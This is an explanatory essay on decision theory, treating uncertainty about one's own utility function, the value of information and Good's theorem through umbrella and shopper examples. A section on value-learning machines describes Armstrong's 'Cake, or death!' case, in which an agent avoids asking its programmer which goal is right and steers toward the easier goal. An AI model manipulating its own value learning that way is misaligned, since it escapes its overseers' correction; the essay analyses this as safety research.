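# Can the value of information be written into a utility function?

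## Utility functions, uncertainty and the value of information

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each outcome such that an agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. The textbook agent knows its own utility function and is unsure only about the world, such as whether it will rain or whether a drug works. People are often unsure about their own utility functions too. Someone ordering an unfamiliar dish may know exactly what is in it but not whether they will like it. One way to model this utility uncertainty is to give the agent a probability distribution over candidate utility functions, any of which may be its own.

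An agent in that position has a reason to find out what it likes before it chooses, and decision theorists usually measure the strength of that reason by the value of information. It is less clear whether the wish to find out can itself be one of the agent's preferences and be assigned a utility, as a liking for apples can. The answer depends on what a utility function is and how much its numbers mean.

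### States, outcomes and acts

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how an agent ought to choose when it does not know what its acts will result in, though it often fails to predict how people do choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the theory with the example of someone deciding whether to bring an umbrella on a long walk. Outcomes are what the walker cares about for its own sake: ending up dry and unencumbered, dry but burdened with an umbrella, or wet. States are features of the world that affect the outcome but are outside the walker's control, here rain or no rain. Acts are what the walker can do. Each combination of an act and a state leads to one outcome.

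| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 |
| Leave umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Where the act has no influence on the state, as with umbrellas and rain, the formula is

EU(a) = Σ_s P(s) · u(a, s),

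in which P(s) is the probability of state s and u(a, s) is the utility of the outcome that act a produces in that state. Taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The walker should take it.

Expected utility theorists often read the probabilities as the agent's degrees of belief, though the formula doesn't require this. The statistician Leonard Savage took this reading furthest in his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*. He defined an act as a function that assigns an outcome to every state, and proved that an agent whose preferences among acts satisfy six axioms behaves as if it had a single probability function over states and a utility function over outcomes. His framework keeps the agent's beliefs, which are about states, separate from its desires, which are about outcomes.

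To keep probability and utility apart, Savage needed the desirability of an outcome to be the same in every state, so the description of an outcome has to include everything that matters to the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with a choice between cocoa and lemonade for the weekend. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather" rather than just "I drink lemonade". However, Savage's proof also requires the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including one that assigns "I drink lemonade in hot weather" to a state in which the weather is cold. Adding such detail to outcomes is nevertheless routine, and the dispute over utility uncertainty is largely about how far one may take it. If an outcome can include the weather, perhaps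 it can also include the agent's own tastes.

### What the numbers mean

Suppose the walker's utilities were 8 for dry and free, 4 for dry and encumbered, and 2 for wet. The ranking of the three outcomes is the same as before, but taking the umbrella now has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. A ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough to determine the choice. The numbers must also reflect how far apart the outcomes are, and we have to explain where that information comes from.

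Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, derived utilities from preferences between gambles. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer the traveller either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two cities, and vary the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Bangkok therefore gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. Both scales describe the same preferences, and the rule u′ = 4u + 1 converts the first into the second.

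A rule that multiplies every utility by a positive number and then adds a constant is a positive affine transformation. The conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit is also one. It shifts the zero and changes the size of the degree, but if one day is twice as far above freezing as another in Celsius, it is also twice as far above freezing in Fahrenheit. Likewise, no positive affine transformation of a utility function changes which of two options has the higher expected utility.

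All this presupposes that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility, and one may ask why anybody should. Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered with a theorem. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, where a lottery is an assignment of probabilities to the outcomes. The theorem rests on four conditions on the agent's preferences among these lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
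- Transitivity: an agent that likes p at least as much as q, and q at least as much as r, likes p at least as much as r.
- Continuity: if q lies between p and r in the agent's ranking, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.
- Independence: the agent's preference between p and q stays the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with any third lottery.

Given these conditions, there is a utility function u such that the agent weakly prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when p's expected utility is at least q's. If a second function v represents the same preferences in this way, then v = αu + β for some constants α > 0 and β. In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) proved both results in Lean 4, a proof assistant that checks every step by machine.

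The first part of the proof generalizes the traveller's method. We assign utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The utility of any other outcome is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Independence then lets us replace each prize in a lottery with its equivalent gamble, which reduces every lottery to some chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. That chance equals the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher chance.

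Critics have attacked independence more than any other condition. In a version of an example by the economist Maurice Allais, there are a hundred numbered tickets, and a person first chooses between $2,400 for certain and a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many people take the certain sum. The person then chooses between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest, and many now choose the $2,500. In the first problem, 66 of the tickets pay $2,400 whichever option the person takes, and in the second they pay nothing. The problems are otherwise identical, so by independence this change should not affect the choice. No utility function yields both choices, yet many of the people who make them do not seem irrational. Preferences of this kind can also lead an agent to turn down free information.

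Even where all four conditions hold, the theorem covers only a single preference relation over a single set of outcomes. Suppose two travellers have the same preferences, including the 3/4 chance that matches Bangkok. One may be delighted to go to Cardiff, while the other sees it as only the least bad option. Even if their utility functions are identical, it does not follow that sending the first to Cardiff and the second to Bangkok does as much good as the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens the assumption that Alice's utility of 10 equals Bob's utility of 10 to the assumption that an A in differential equations equals an A in basket weaving. A utility of 0 also does not mean that an outcome is worthless, since the zero is as arbitrary as the unit. Economists know the problem of comparing utilities mainly as one about comparing people, but it arises just as much for one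 person with two candidate utility functions.

### The value of an observation

The value of information is the expected utility of choosing after an observation minus the expected utility of choosing without it. If the walker hears a perfect forecast before leaving, they will take the umbrella only when it is going to rain, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. Without the forecast the best they can do is 5, so the forecast is worth 2.

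Most observations are less than perfect. Write e for a possible observation and P(s | e) for the agent's probability of state s once it has made that observation. Under the usual rule of learning, conditionalisation, this equals the probability that the agent already gave to s on the supposition of e. The value of information is then

Σ_e P(e) · max_a Σ_s P(s | e) · u(a, s) − max_a Σ_s P(s) · u(a, s),

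where "max_a" means that the agent picks the best act available. In the first term the agent picks separately for each observation, and in the second it has to pick once for all of them.

If a forecast is right 80 per cent of the time, in rain and in dry weather alike, a prediction of dry weather raises the walker's probability of a dry day from 0.4 to about 0.73. Leaving the umbrella then has an expected utility of about 7.3, which is higher than that of taking it. Averaged over both forecasts, the walker's expected utility is 6, and the forecast is worth 1. At 55 per cent accuracy, the forecast is worth nothing. A prediction of dry weather then raises the probability of a dry day only to about 0.45, so the walker learns something about the weather but still takes the umbrella.

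The value of information also depends on the options the agent can choose from. Even a perfect forecast has a value of zero for a walker who owns no umbrella. The value depends on the unit of utility too. Doubling every entry in the walker's table doubles the value of the forecast, but adding 100 to every entry leaves it unchanged because the constant cancels. A value of 2 is therefore meaningful only relative to other differences in utility, and here it is one fifth of the difference between being wet and being dry and free.

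On this account, an agent should seek more evidence when the expected utility of seeking it and then deciding exceeds that of deciding at once. An agent should therefore seek a forecast that costs less than it is worth, and a free one cannot lower expected utility. The statistician I. J. Good made this last result prominent in 1967, though Ramsey and Savage had anticipated it. No outcome in the walker's table is "knows the forecast". The walker cares about being dry and having free hands, and the 2 units come entirely from better decisions about those things.

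### A shopper who does not know what they like

Now suppose an agent does not know its own utility function. For example, a shopper choosing between carrots, apples and a mixed bag does not know whether they like carrots or apples. Let θ_C be the hypothesis that they like carrots and θ_A the hypothesis that they like apples, each with probability 1/2. Each hypothesis θ has a candidate utility function, u_θ, whose values are in that hypothesis's column.

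| | θ_C: likes carrots (probability 1/2) | θ_A: likes apples (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Carrots | 10 | 0 |
| Apples | 0 | 10 |
| Mixed bag | 6 | 6 |

Like the walker's table, this one has options down the side, possibilities with their probabilities along the top, and a number in every cell. The tables differ in what changes between columns. Rain changes which outcome the walker gets, while the utility of being wet stays at 0. The shopper who buys carrots gets carrots in either column, but the utility of having them changes. This leaves open whether doubt about utility is a separate kind of doubt or ordinary doubt about a fact that someone has left out of the description of the outcomes. If it is ordinary doubt, the shopper's taste is just another unknown fact, like the rain, and the theory needs no addition.

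The shopper may also want to taste a carrot and an apple before paying, a motive that the table leaves out. One can treat this wish, like the walker's interest in the forecast, as a by-product of another want, here the want for a good meal. Or one can try to write it as a utility function in its own right, one that assigns numbers to what the shopper knows as well as to what they eat. It is not obvious that this is possible, or that the result would still be a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

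The two tens are comparable only if something other than the theorem puts utilities under θ_A and θ_C on a common scale. The theorem lets us multiply the apple column by a hundred and leave the carrot column alone, because each column by itself would still represent the same preferences. But doing so would change the result of a calculation that averages across the columns. We also need a common scale when two utility functions cover different sets of outcomes, and when an agent has to weigh knowledge against food.

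## Treating an unknown utility function as an unknown fact

The simplest way to treat the shopper's taste as an unknown fact is to include it in the description of each outcome. "Carrots" then becomes two outcomes: carrots for someone who likes carrots, and carrots for someone who likes apples. The shopper may not know what utility to give "carrots", but they know what utility to give each of the two outcomes.

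### Adding the utility function to the outcome

In general, we start with a set of outcomes x and a set of hypotheses θ, each with its candidate utility function u_θ, and take three steps:

1. Replace every outcome x with the pairs (x, θ), one for each hypothesis. These pairs make up an extended space of outcomes.
2. Define one utility function on the pairs by U*(x, θ) = u_θ(x).
3. Give each pair a probability and rank acts by the expected value of U*.

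If act a does not influence θ and outcome x carries no information about θ, the probability of (x, θ) under a is P(x | a) · P(θ), where P(x | a) is the probability that a leads to x. The agent now knows its utility function, U*, and is unsure only about which pair (x, θ) it will get.

A comment on *Pinpointing Utility*, a post on the forum LessWrong about what utility numbers mean, gives the example of a lottery that yields A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. The agent thinks its preferences are equally likely to be those of U1 or U2. The lottery is then over four pairs, with probability 1/6 each for (A, U1) and (A, U2) and 1/3 each for (B, U1) and (B, U2). The post's running example is a wizard who turns people into whales. If you might become a whale and have no idea whether you would like it, you can think of this as one chance of becoming a whale and liking it and another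 of becoming a whale and not liking it.

The economist John Harsanyi used the same device much earlier for a different purpose. He imagined an observer who has to judge arrangements for a society without knowing which of its members they will be. The observer compares lotteries over pairs (x, i), each of which means facing outcome x as person i. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, treat doubt about value as formally analogous to this doubt about identity. An agent with two candidate utility functions is in much the same position as an observer who will be one of two people.

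### The collapse to an average

The expected value of U* under act a is

Σ_x Σ_θ P(x | a) · P(θ) · u_θ(x) = Σ_x P(x | a) · ū(x), where ū(x) = Σ_θ P(θ) · u_θ(x).

The function ū is the mixture utility, the average of the candidates weighted by their probabilities. It assigns numbers to the original outcomes, so θ no longer appears in the calculation. For the shopper, carrots get ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, apples get ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5, and the mixed bag gets 6, so the shopper should buy the mixed bag. A second shopper who was certain of valuing carrots at 5, apples at 5 and the mixed bag at 6 would do the same, and we could not tell the two shoppers apart from any choice among these three options.

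This collapse works only if θ is independent of the act and the shopper learns nothing more about θ before choosing. A shopper who could find out their taste before paying would get 10 either way, but ū can't represent that possibility.

The candidates must also be utility functions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, so that each values a gamble at its expected utility. Otherwise, an option's overall value can depend on how we average. *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty* (Dietrich 2019) gives the example of an agent that assigns probability 1/2 to each of two risk-averse valuations. One option leads for certain to an outcome worth 4 on the first valuation and 0 on the second. The other is a fair coin toss between an outcome worth 4 on both valuations and an outcome worth 0 on both. Because of the risk aversion, the toss is worth 1 on each valuation, not 2. If we average the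 two valuations of each option, the sure outcome gets 2 and the toss gets 1. If we average over pairs of outcome and valuation, both get 2. Dietrich proved that all such ways of averaging agree exactly when the agent gives no probability to valuations that depart from expected utility. The extended space is therefore less helpful to somebody who doubts expected utility theory.

### How much the extension settles

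In the thread on *Pinpointing Utility*, a reader asked how to maximise expected utility without knowing one's own preferences. Its author at first replied that nobody knew. Utilities from different functions could not be compared or added, so for now one had to pick a function and hope for the best. Later in the thread, after working through the mathematics with a friend, the author reported that they were both "pretty sure" that adding the unknown preferences to the outcomes was a fully general solution. Their one reservation was that the candidate utility functions and their probabilities do not determine how much weight each candidate should get.

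The writer set out the reasoning in a follow-up post, *An attempt at preference uncertainty using VNM*. The argument starts from a modest requirement: an agent that became certain of one candidate should have exactly that candidate's preferences. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the overall utility function must then have the form

U*(x, θ) = k_θ · u_θ(x) + c_θ,

with a positive weight k_θ and a constant c_θ for each candidate. The definition U*(x, θ) = u_θ(x) is the special case in which somebody has already put the candidates on a common scale. The solution is general in that any set of candidates fits this form. It doesn't tell the agent what the weights are, and with n candidates there are n − 1 of them left to choose once one has fixed the overall unit.

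Another commenter denied that the utility function had ever been in doubt. The commenter argued that if you don't know whether you like carrots, you are missing a fact about eating carrots, and that all doubt about a utility function is really doubt about how the being that has it experiences things. The post's writer objected that utility is about planning, not enjoyment. The commenter then revised the claim to say that the hidden doubt is about how to weigh the experiences that give rise to a utility function.

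The original claim fits the shopper well, since they could settle the matter by eating a carrot, but it fits moral doubt less well. Dietrich and Jabarian mention parents who are certain of all the relevant empirical facts and still wonder how valuable a child's autonomy is. The extended space can include the parents' doubt too, because θ can stand for any hypothesis to which they give a probability. When a reader of *Utility quilting*, another LessWrong post, asked about this treatment, the writer accepted that someone who changes their moral beliefs after hearing an argument is updating a belief, much as if they had been unsure how sore their teeth were. This treatment gives a way to calculate with moral doubt, but it doesn't show that there is a moral fact of the same kind as a toothache.

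The most persistent objection in the *Pinpointing Utility* thread was that the construction starts a regress. To weigh the candidates, the agent has to consult its utility function, which is what it is unsure about. Its utility function might also specify how to handle this doubt, but the agent is unsure about that too. The commenter who raised the problem suspected that it would prove harmless once formalised, and that one could "take the limit". The post's writer replied that no limit was needed, because the candidates do not contain the weights. The agent has to get the weights from wherever it got the candidates, which in the moral case means from more moral reasoning.

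This reply works only if the reasoning arrives at definite weights. In the comments on *An attempt at preference uncertainty using VNM*, a reader called Karl showed that otherwise the result can depend on which candidate utility function we hold fixed. In the shopper's terms, suppose the apple column should count either twice or half as much as the carrot column, with equal probability. If we hold the carrot column fixed, the apple column's average weight is (2 + ½)/2 = 1.25, and apples come out ahead. If we hold the apple column fixed, the carrot column's average weight is 1.25, and carrots come out ahead. Each choice of weights yields another utility function, so the agent has a new set of candidates to weigh, and Karl saw no end to this.

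A different commenter on the same post proposed starting with preferences between pairs and leaving the weights until later. The shopper would say whether they would rather have carrots as a carrot lover or apples as an apple lover, and at what odds they would trade a chance of one for a chance of the other. If their answers satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, the theorem yields U* with the weights already in it. A shopper who is unsure of these answers can add another component to the pairs and apply the theorem again. The commenter noted that one can do this any finite number of times, but that the usual proof does not cover infinitely many added components.

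This seems to be the best answer to the regress, though it doesn't remove the underlying difficulty. The regress stops wherever the agent has settled preferences between pairs. Most people could probably say that being an apple lover with apples is about as good as being a carrot lover with carrots. It is much harder to compare how bad it is to eat meat if doing so is wrong with how bad it is to go without meat if eating it is harmless.

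### Twice the value and twice the quantity

Changing the outcomes instead might avoid the need for pairs. Chris Leong (2019), in *Is there a difference between uncertainty over your utility function and uncertainty over outcomes?*, suggested that someone who discovers that apples are worth twice as much as they thought could pretend to have received twice as many apples. Doubt about the value of apples would then become doubt about their number, which is an ordinary fact.

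A commenter objected that twice as many apples are not usually worth twice as much, because utility is not linear in quantity. Leong replied that one can adjust the multiplier. For example, if the utility of n apples is √n, four times as many apples are worth twice as much. This adjustment works only if, for every outcome and every hypothesis, some quantity of apples has the right utility. Suppose the utility of n apples is n/(n + 1), which is always below 1. Nine apples have a utility of 0.9, so no number of apples is worth twice as much as nine.

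Another commenter asked whether someone who discovers that apples have negative value should pretend to have received a negative number of them. Leong answered that one could take apples away. But someone who has no apples cannot lose any, and losing apples one does have is a new outcome that may itself be bad.

Even where the substitution works, it does no more than the pair (three apples, θ). The pair leaves the number of apples unchanged and records separately which utility function applies, so it needs no equivalent quantity. Saying "twice as much" also assumes that we can compare the value of apples across the two hypotheses, and Scott Garrabrant replied to Leong that such comparisons depend on a choice of scale.

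### Savage's states

Dietrich and Jabarian deny that doubt about value can be reduced to the ordinary doubt of decision theory. They consider the proposal to include the correct valuation in Savage's states, alongside facts such as the weather, so that a state determines both what happens and how good it is. They argue that this goes beyond even standard theories of state-dependent utility, and that it would undermine the separation of beliefs from values on which the theory of choice rests. They make this argument in a footnote without developing it, but the shopper's table shows why it matters.

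Suppose the shopper gives θ_C a probability of 2/3 and θ_A 1/3, and the numbers in the apple column are doubled. Carrots then have an expected utility of ⅔ × 10 ≈ 6.7, apples ⅓ × 20 ≈ 6.7, and the mixed bag ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × 12 = 8. These are the old values of 5, 5 and 6 multiplied by 4/3, so the shopper has the same preferences as before. We could not tell from their choices whether they think a taste for carrots is more likely or a taste for apples is more important. Savage avoids this problem by requiring an outcome to have the same utility in every state.

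We can meet his requirement by moving θ from the state to the outcome, as U* does. "Carrots, for someone who likes them" has the same utility in every state. But this brings back the difficulty about lemonade, because Savage's theorem would need preferences over impossible acts that produce this outcome in states where the shopper dislikes carrots. Part of the objection therefore applies to any fact that changes how good an outcome is. However, we can observe the lemonade drinker's choices on days when they know the weather, whereas the shopper cannot arrange to have one taste today and the other tomorrow and then trade between them.

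The objection therefore counts against the claim that Savage's theorem already covers utility uncertainty and lets us derive the agent's probabilities for θ from its choices. It does not affect the arithmetic of U*. Dietrich and Jabarian also average over pairs of outcomes and valuations, but they take the probabilities as given. In the earlier version of the paper, Dietrich mentions an exception to the objection. Riedener (2020), in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty*, considers an agent that is unsure which ranking of options by goodness is correct, and that has an overall ranking which takes this uncertainty into account. He proved that the overall ranking has an essentially unique expected utility representation if it and each candidate ranking satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and if it respects any agreement among the candidates. The proof starts from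 judgements about which options are better in light of the agent's uncertainty, so observing what the agent buys would not be enough.

### Acts that influence the answer

So far the constants c_θ have not mattered, because they add the same number, Σ_θ P(θ) · c_θ, to the expected utility of every act. This is why, as Dietrich and Jabarian note, averaging the candidates requires only that we compare their units, not their levels. *An attempt at preference uncertainty using VNM* relies here on the explicit assumption that actions cannot change what is right. If they can, the added term becomes Σ_θ P(θ | a) · c_θ, which may differ between acts.

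Tastes can change. Suppose the shopper could eat an apple every day for a month, at no cost, and would then have a 0.9 probability of liking apples. Buying apples after the month has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 = 9, which beats 6 for buying the mixed bag now. Adding 100 to every number in the carrot column would not change the choices of a shopper who was certain of liking carrots. But for the uncertain shopper, the mixed bag would then have an expected utility of ½ × 106 + ½ × 6 = 56, while the month of apples followed by buying apples would have 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19, so the shopper should leave their taste alone. The shopper now has to decide whether it is better to be a person who likes carrots than one who likes apples, apart from what there is to eat, and cannot decide this from either candidate utility function.

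An act can cause similar trouble by changing only what the agent will believe about θ. The standard illustration comes from proposals for machines that learn what to value. Dewey, in *Value loading*, describes an agent that picks the act a with the highest value of

Σ_w P(w | e, a) · Σ_u u(w) · P(C(u) | w),

where w is a possible world, e is the agent's evidence so far and C(u) is the statement that u is the correct utility function. A commenter pointed out that the inner sum depends only on w, so it is itself just a utility function written in a complicated way. This is the collapse to a mixture again, with a different mixture in each world. But a world includes the agent's own acts and what people have told it. Dewey warns that the formula goes wrong if the agent can act so as to change the expected probability that a given function is correct.

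The LessWrong post *Cake, or death!* gives a numerical example, and *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) presents the same case formally. An agent has two candidate utility functions, one that assigns 1 to each cake it bakes and one that assigns 1 to each death it causes, and it thinks they are equally likely to be correct. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and before acting it can ask its programmer, without penalty, which function is correct. The table shows the expected utility of asking and not asking under three assumptions.

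| | Ask | Don't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Agent judges later acts by its present mixture | 1 | 1.5 |
| Agent judges each act by the function that is correct in that world | 2 | 1.5 |
| As in the second row, but the agent already knows that the answer would be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

In the first row, an agent that asks expects to bake a cake if the programmer says "cake" and to cause three deaths otherwise. It values these outcomes at 0.5 and 1.5, so it values asking at 1 on average. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which it values at 1.5. The mistake is to use the mixture for choices that the agent will make after learning more. The second row corrects this by valuing each outcome with the function that is correct in that world, so asking is worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2. A comment on *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*, a post about machines that learn their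 goals from people, gives the correction as I_u · u + I_v · v, where exactly one of the indicators I_u and I_v equals 1 in any given world and the other equals 0. This is U* in another notation.

The third row is harder to fix. The agent knows that it would hear "cake", but it won't count cake as correct until it hears the answer. If it asks, it will bake one cake and get 1. If it doesn't, it stays evenly divided between the two functions and gets 1.5 from three deaths, so it prefers not to ask. If the options had been three cakes or one death, it would have given up some utility to ask. Either way, it steers towards the function that is easier to satisfy. One commenter on *Proper value learning through indifference* compared this to a scientist who picks the data to support a favourite hypothesis.

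Armstrong requires that no act change the expected probability of any candidate. In the notation used here, P(θ | a) = P(θ) for every act a and every θ. The agent may still learn, since asking can move a probability from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but the possible changes must average to zero. Ordinary Bayesian beliefs about facts the agent cannot influence always meet this condition. The constants c_θ cancel, whatever their values, exactly when it holds.

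But the condition isn't sufficient. Armstrong considers an agent that can make either three of one thing or one of the other, where the two things are cake and death, and that will learn which is easier to make before it has to choose. If it asks about its values, it will hear that the harder one is right. By symmetry, asking leaves both expected probabilities at 0.5. Yet the agent's expected utility is 1 if it asks, because it will make one of the harder thing, and 1.5 if it doesn't, because it will make three of the easier thing. Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition so that it must hold given any fact h: P(θ | h, a) = P(θ | h). If the agent learns that death is easier, it must then conclude that cake is right, whether or not it has asked.

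A commenter on *Cake, or death!* suggested the simpler remedy of letting a world specify what would happen under each of the agent's possible strategies. A world then includes what the programmer would say if asked, even if the agent never asks. An agent that knows the answer would be "cake" knows it is in a world where cake is right, and it gains nothing by not asking. This makes θ a state, like the rain in the umbrella example.

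The remedy does not help the shopper who can train their palate, because eating apples for a month would change their taste itself, not just their beliefs about it. They can still use U*, but the two candidate utility functions must share a zero as well as a unit.

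## How information about one's own utility gains value

Suppose the shopper cannot change what they like but can find out more about it before they pay. The greengrocer offers them a free slice each of carrot and apple. We cannot work out what the slices are worth from the mixture utility, because tasting would change the probabilities. We need to know how well the shopper can do at every set of probabilities they might have after tasting.

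### The shape of the value function

Let p be the shopper's probability of θ_C, the hypothesis that they like carrots. Carrots then have an expected utility of 10p and apples 10(1 − p), while the mixed bag has 6 whatever p is. The shopper will pick the best of the three, so the highest expected utility they can reach is

V(p) = max(10p, 10(1 − p), 6).

V is the shopper's value function over beliefs. When p is below 0.4, the shopper buys apples, and V falls as p rises. Between 0.4 and 0.6, they buy the mixed bag, and V stays at 6. Above 0.6, they buy carrots, and V rises back to 10 at p = 1.

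Without tasting, p is 0.5 and the shopper gets 6 from the mixed bag. If the slices reveal the shopper's taste for certain, p moves to 0 or 1, and V is 10 at both ends. The test is therefore worth 10 − 6 = 4. A test that is right 80 per cent of the time moves p to 0.8 or 0.2, where V is 8, so it is worth 2. A test that is right 55 per cent of the time moves p to 0.55 or 0.45, where V is still 6. The shopper buys the mixed bag either way, so the test is worth nothing.

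No test has a negative value here because V is convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A test replaces the present p with several possible later values whose average is p. Because V is convex, its average at those later values is at least V(p).

### Good's theorem

The same argument works for any number of hypotheses and options. Write p for the whole list of probabilities, one for each θ, and let

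V(p) = max_a Σ_θ P(θ) · u_θ(a).

The proof has four steps.

1. For any fixed option, expected utility is linear in the probabilities. If we mix two lists of probabilities, q and r, in the proportions λ and 1 − λ, the option's expected utility at the mixture is λ times its value at q plus 1 − λ times its value at r.
2. V is therefore convex. Let a be the best option at the mixture. Its expected utility at q is at most V(q), and at r it is at most V(r). So V at the mixture is at most λV(q) + (1 − λ)V(r).
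3. An agent that updates by conditionalisation expects its later probabilities to average out to its present ones, because Σ_e P(e) · P(θ | e) = P(θ).
4. Jensen's inequality states that the average value of a convex function is at least its value at the average. Writing p_e for the agent's probabilities after observation e, we get Σ_e P(e) · V(p_e) ≥ V(p).

The value of information is the left side minus the right side, so it cannot be negative. It is zero exactly when the same option is best, or tied for best, after every possible result.

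Good's own proof does not use convexity. As Torsell (2024) presents it in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, we split each option's expected utility into the parts that come from each possible result. For the shopper's 80 per cent test, the parts are as follows.

| | Test points to carrots | Test points to apples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrots | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Apples | 1 | 4 | 5 |
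| Mixed bag | 3 | 3 | 6 |

A shopper who chooses before the test has to pick one row, and the best row total is 6. Choosing after the test lets the shopper take the highest number in each column, which gives 4 + 4 = 8. This total can never be lower than the best row total, because the shopper could still pick the same row in every column.

Good was answering a challenge that the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised in 1957. Some philosophers held that a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence. On this view, the probability that a horse will win given only its jockey's name is just as correct as the probability given everything we know about the race. Ayer asked why we should prefer to bet on the probability that uses all the evidence. Good replied that the bettor can expect to do better by using the extra evidence. Torsell points out that the Polish logician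 Janina Hosiasson published a similar argument about a series of bets in 1931.

Ramsey had a proof in the 1920s, though his note, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, appeared only in 1990. He considered an agent that can adjust its act continuously, and showed that the second derivative of its value function is positive. The graph then has no straight stretches, so any evidence that changes the agent's probabilities has a positive value. The shopper could adjust continuously if the greengrocer filled bags in any proportion. Suppose a bag in which a share x is carrots has utility 10(1 − (1 − x)²) for a carrot lover and 10(1 − x²) for an apple lover. The best share is then x = p, and V(p) = 10(1 − p(1 − p)), a smooth curve. The 55 per cent test is now worth 0.025, because the shopper can respond by raising the share of carrots from 50 to 55 per cent. It was worth nothing when the shop offered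 only three options, because the evidence was too weak to move the shopper from one to another.

### What the proof assumes

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, spells out several assumptions that the short proofs leave implicit. With the ones that doubt about utility adds, the list is:

- The observation is free. It costs no money, time or discomfort.
- Making the observation does not affect the relevant facts or the available options. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and makes sure that it is dry by lighting it. The shopper's slices must not fill them up or give them a new taste for apples.
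- The agent is certain that it will update by conditionalisation and then choose the best option. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a worm in the brain to make them believe the opposite of whatever they observe, and a compulsive loser who learns correctly and then picks the worst act.
- The agent ranks acts by expected utility in Savage's sense, with probabilities for the states that do not depend on the act.
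- The agent judges its later choices by whichever candidate utility function is correct, as U* does, and not by its present mixture.
- The candidates are on a common scale. If we doubled the numbers in the apple column, the shopper would buy apples without a test, and a perfect test would be worth 5.

Where some of these assumptions fail, an agent can have reason to turn down free information.

Skyrms shows that the theorem holds even if the agent doesn't learn a definite proposition. This matters for tastes, since it is hard to say what proposition someone learns from a bite of carrot. It is enough that the agent trusts its future opinion. For example, given that its later probability for a hypothesis will be 0.8, its present probability for that hypothesis is 0.8. Its present probabilities then equal the average of its possible later ones, and Jensen's inequality applies as before. The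 experience can therefore be one that the agent couldn't put into words, or even a stretch of thinking with no new observation.

### Uncertainty, information gain and value

It is tempting to think that an agent will be more cautious the less sure it is of its own utility function. In *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, Michael Cohen argues that this intuition is slightly wrong. However uncertain an agent is, if it does not expect any future observation to change its probabilities, it will act as if its utility function were the mixture. Cohen suggests that the intuition is really about expected learning, and proposes to measure this by the information gain,

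Σ_e P(e) Σ_θ P(θ | e) · log₂ (P(θ | e) / P(θ)).

The inner sum is the relative entropy, in bits, of the agent's later probabilities with respect to its present ones. An agent that expects a large information gain would then act conservatively until it knows more.

The negative half of this argument is correct. If the information gain is zero, no possible result changes the probabilities, so the value of information is also zero and the agent is left with V(p), the expected utility of the best option under the mixture. Doubt still has an effect without learning. The shopper who cannot taste anything buys the mixed bag, which neither a known carrot lover nor a known apple lover would do. This is a kind of caution that comes from uncertainty alone. However, the shopper differs from someone whose known utility function is the mixture only if the shopper can learn.

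A reader of the post objected that an agent would hold back to learn only if it had a deeper utility function that gave weight to discovering the first one. Another commenter replied that the agent doesn't need a deeper function, because it can imagine that someone has drawn a utility function at random from the candidates, using the agent's own probabilities, and will score it on that function. The agent then wants to know which function was drawn, because knowing will help it get a better score. This is the extended utility function U* again, and a shopper who maximises its expected value will accept the slices. Cohen and most of the commenters were interested in the safety of artificial agents, but the point holds for any agent.

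Cohen's positive proposal is less successful, because information gain is a poor guide to whether learning will change what an agent does. The greengrocer might offer five tests. One of them, the "rare sign", gives an unmistakable sign to one carrot lover in 25 and to no apple lovers.

| Test | Information gain (bits) | Value with the mixed bag on sale | Value without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 55% of the time | 0.007 | 0 | 0.5 |
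| Rare sign | 0.020 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Right 60% of the time | 0.029 | 0 | 1 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.278 | 2 | 3 |
| Always right | 1 | 4 | 5 |

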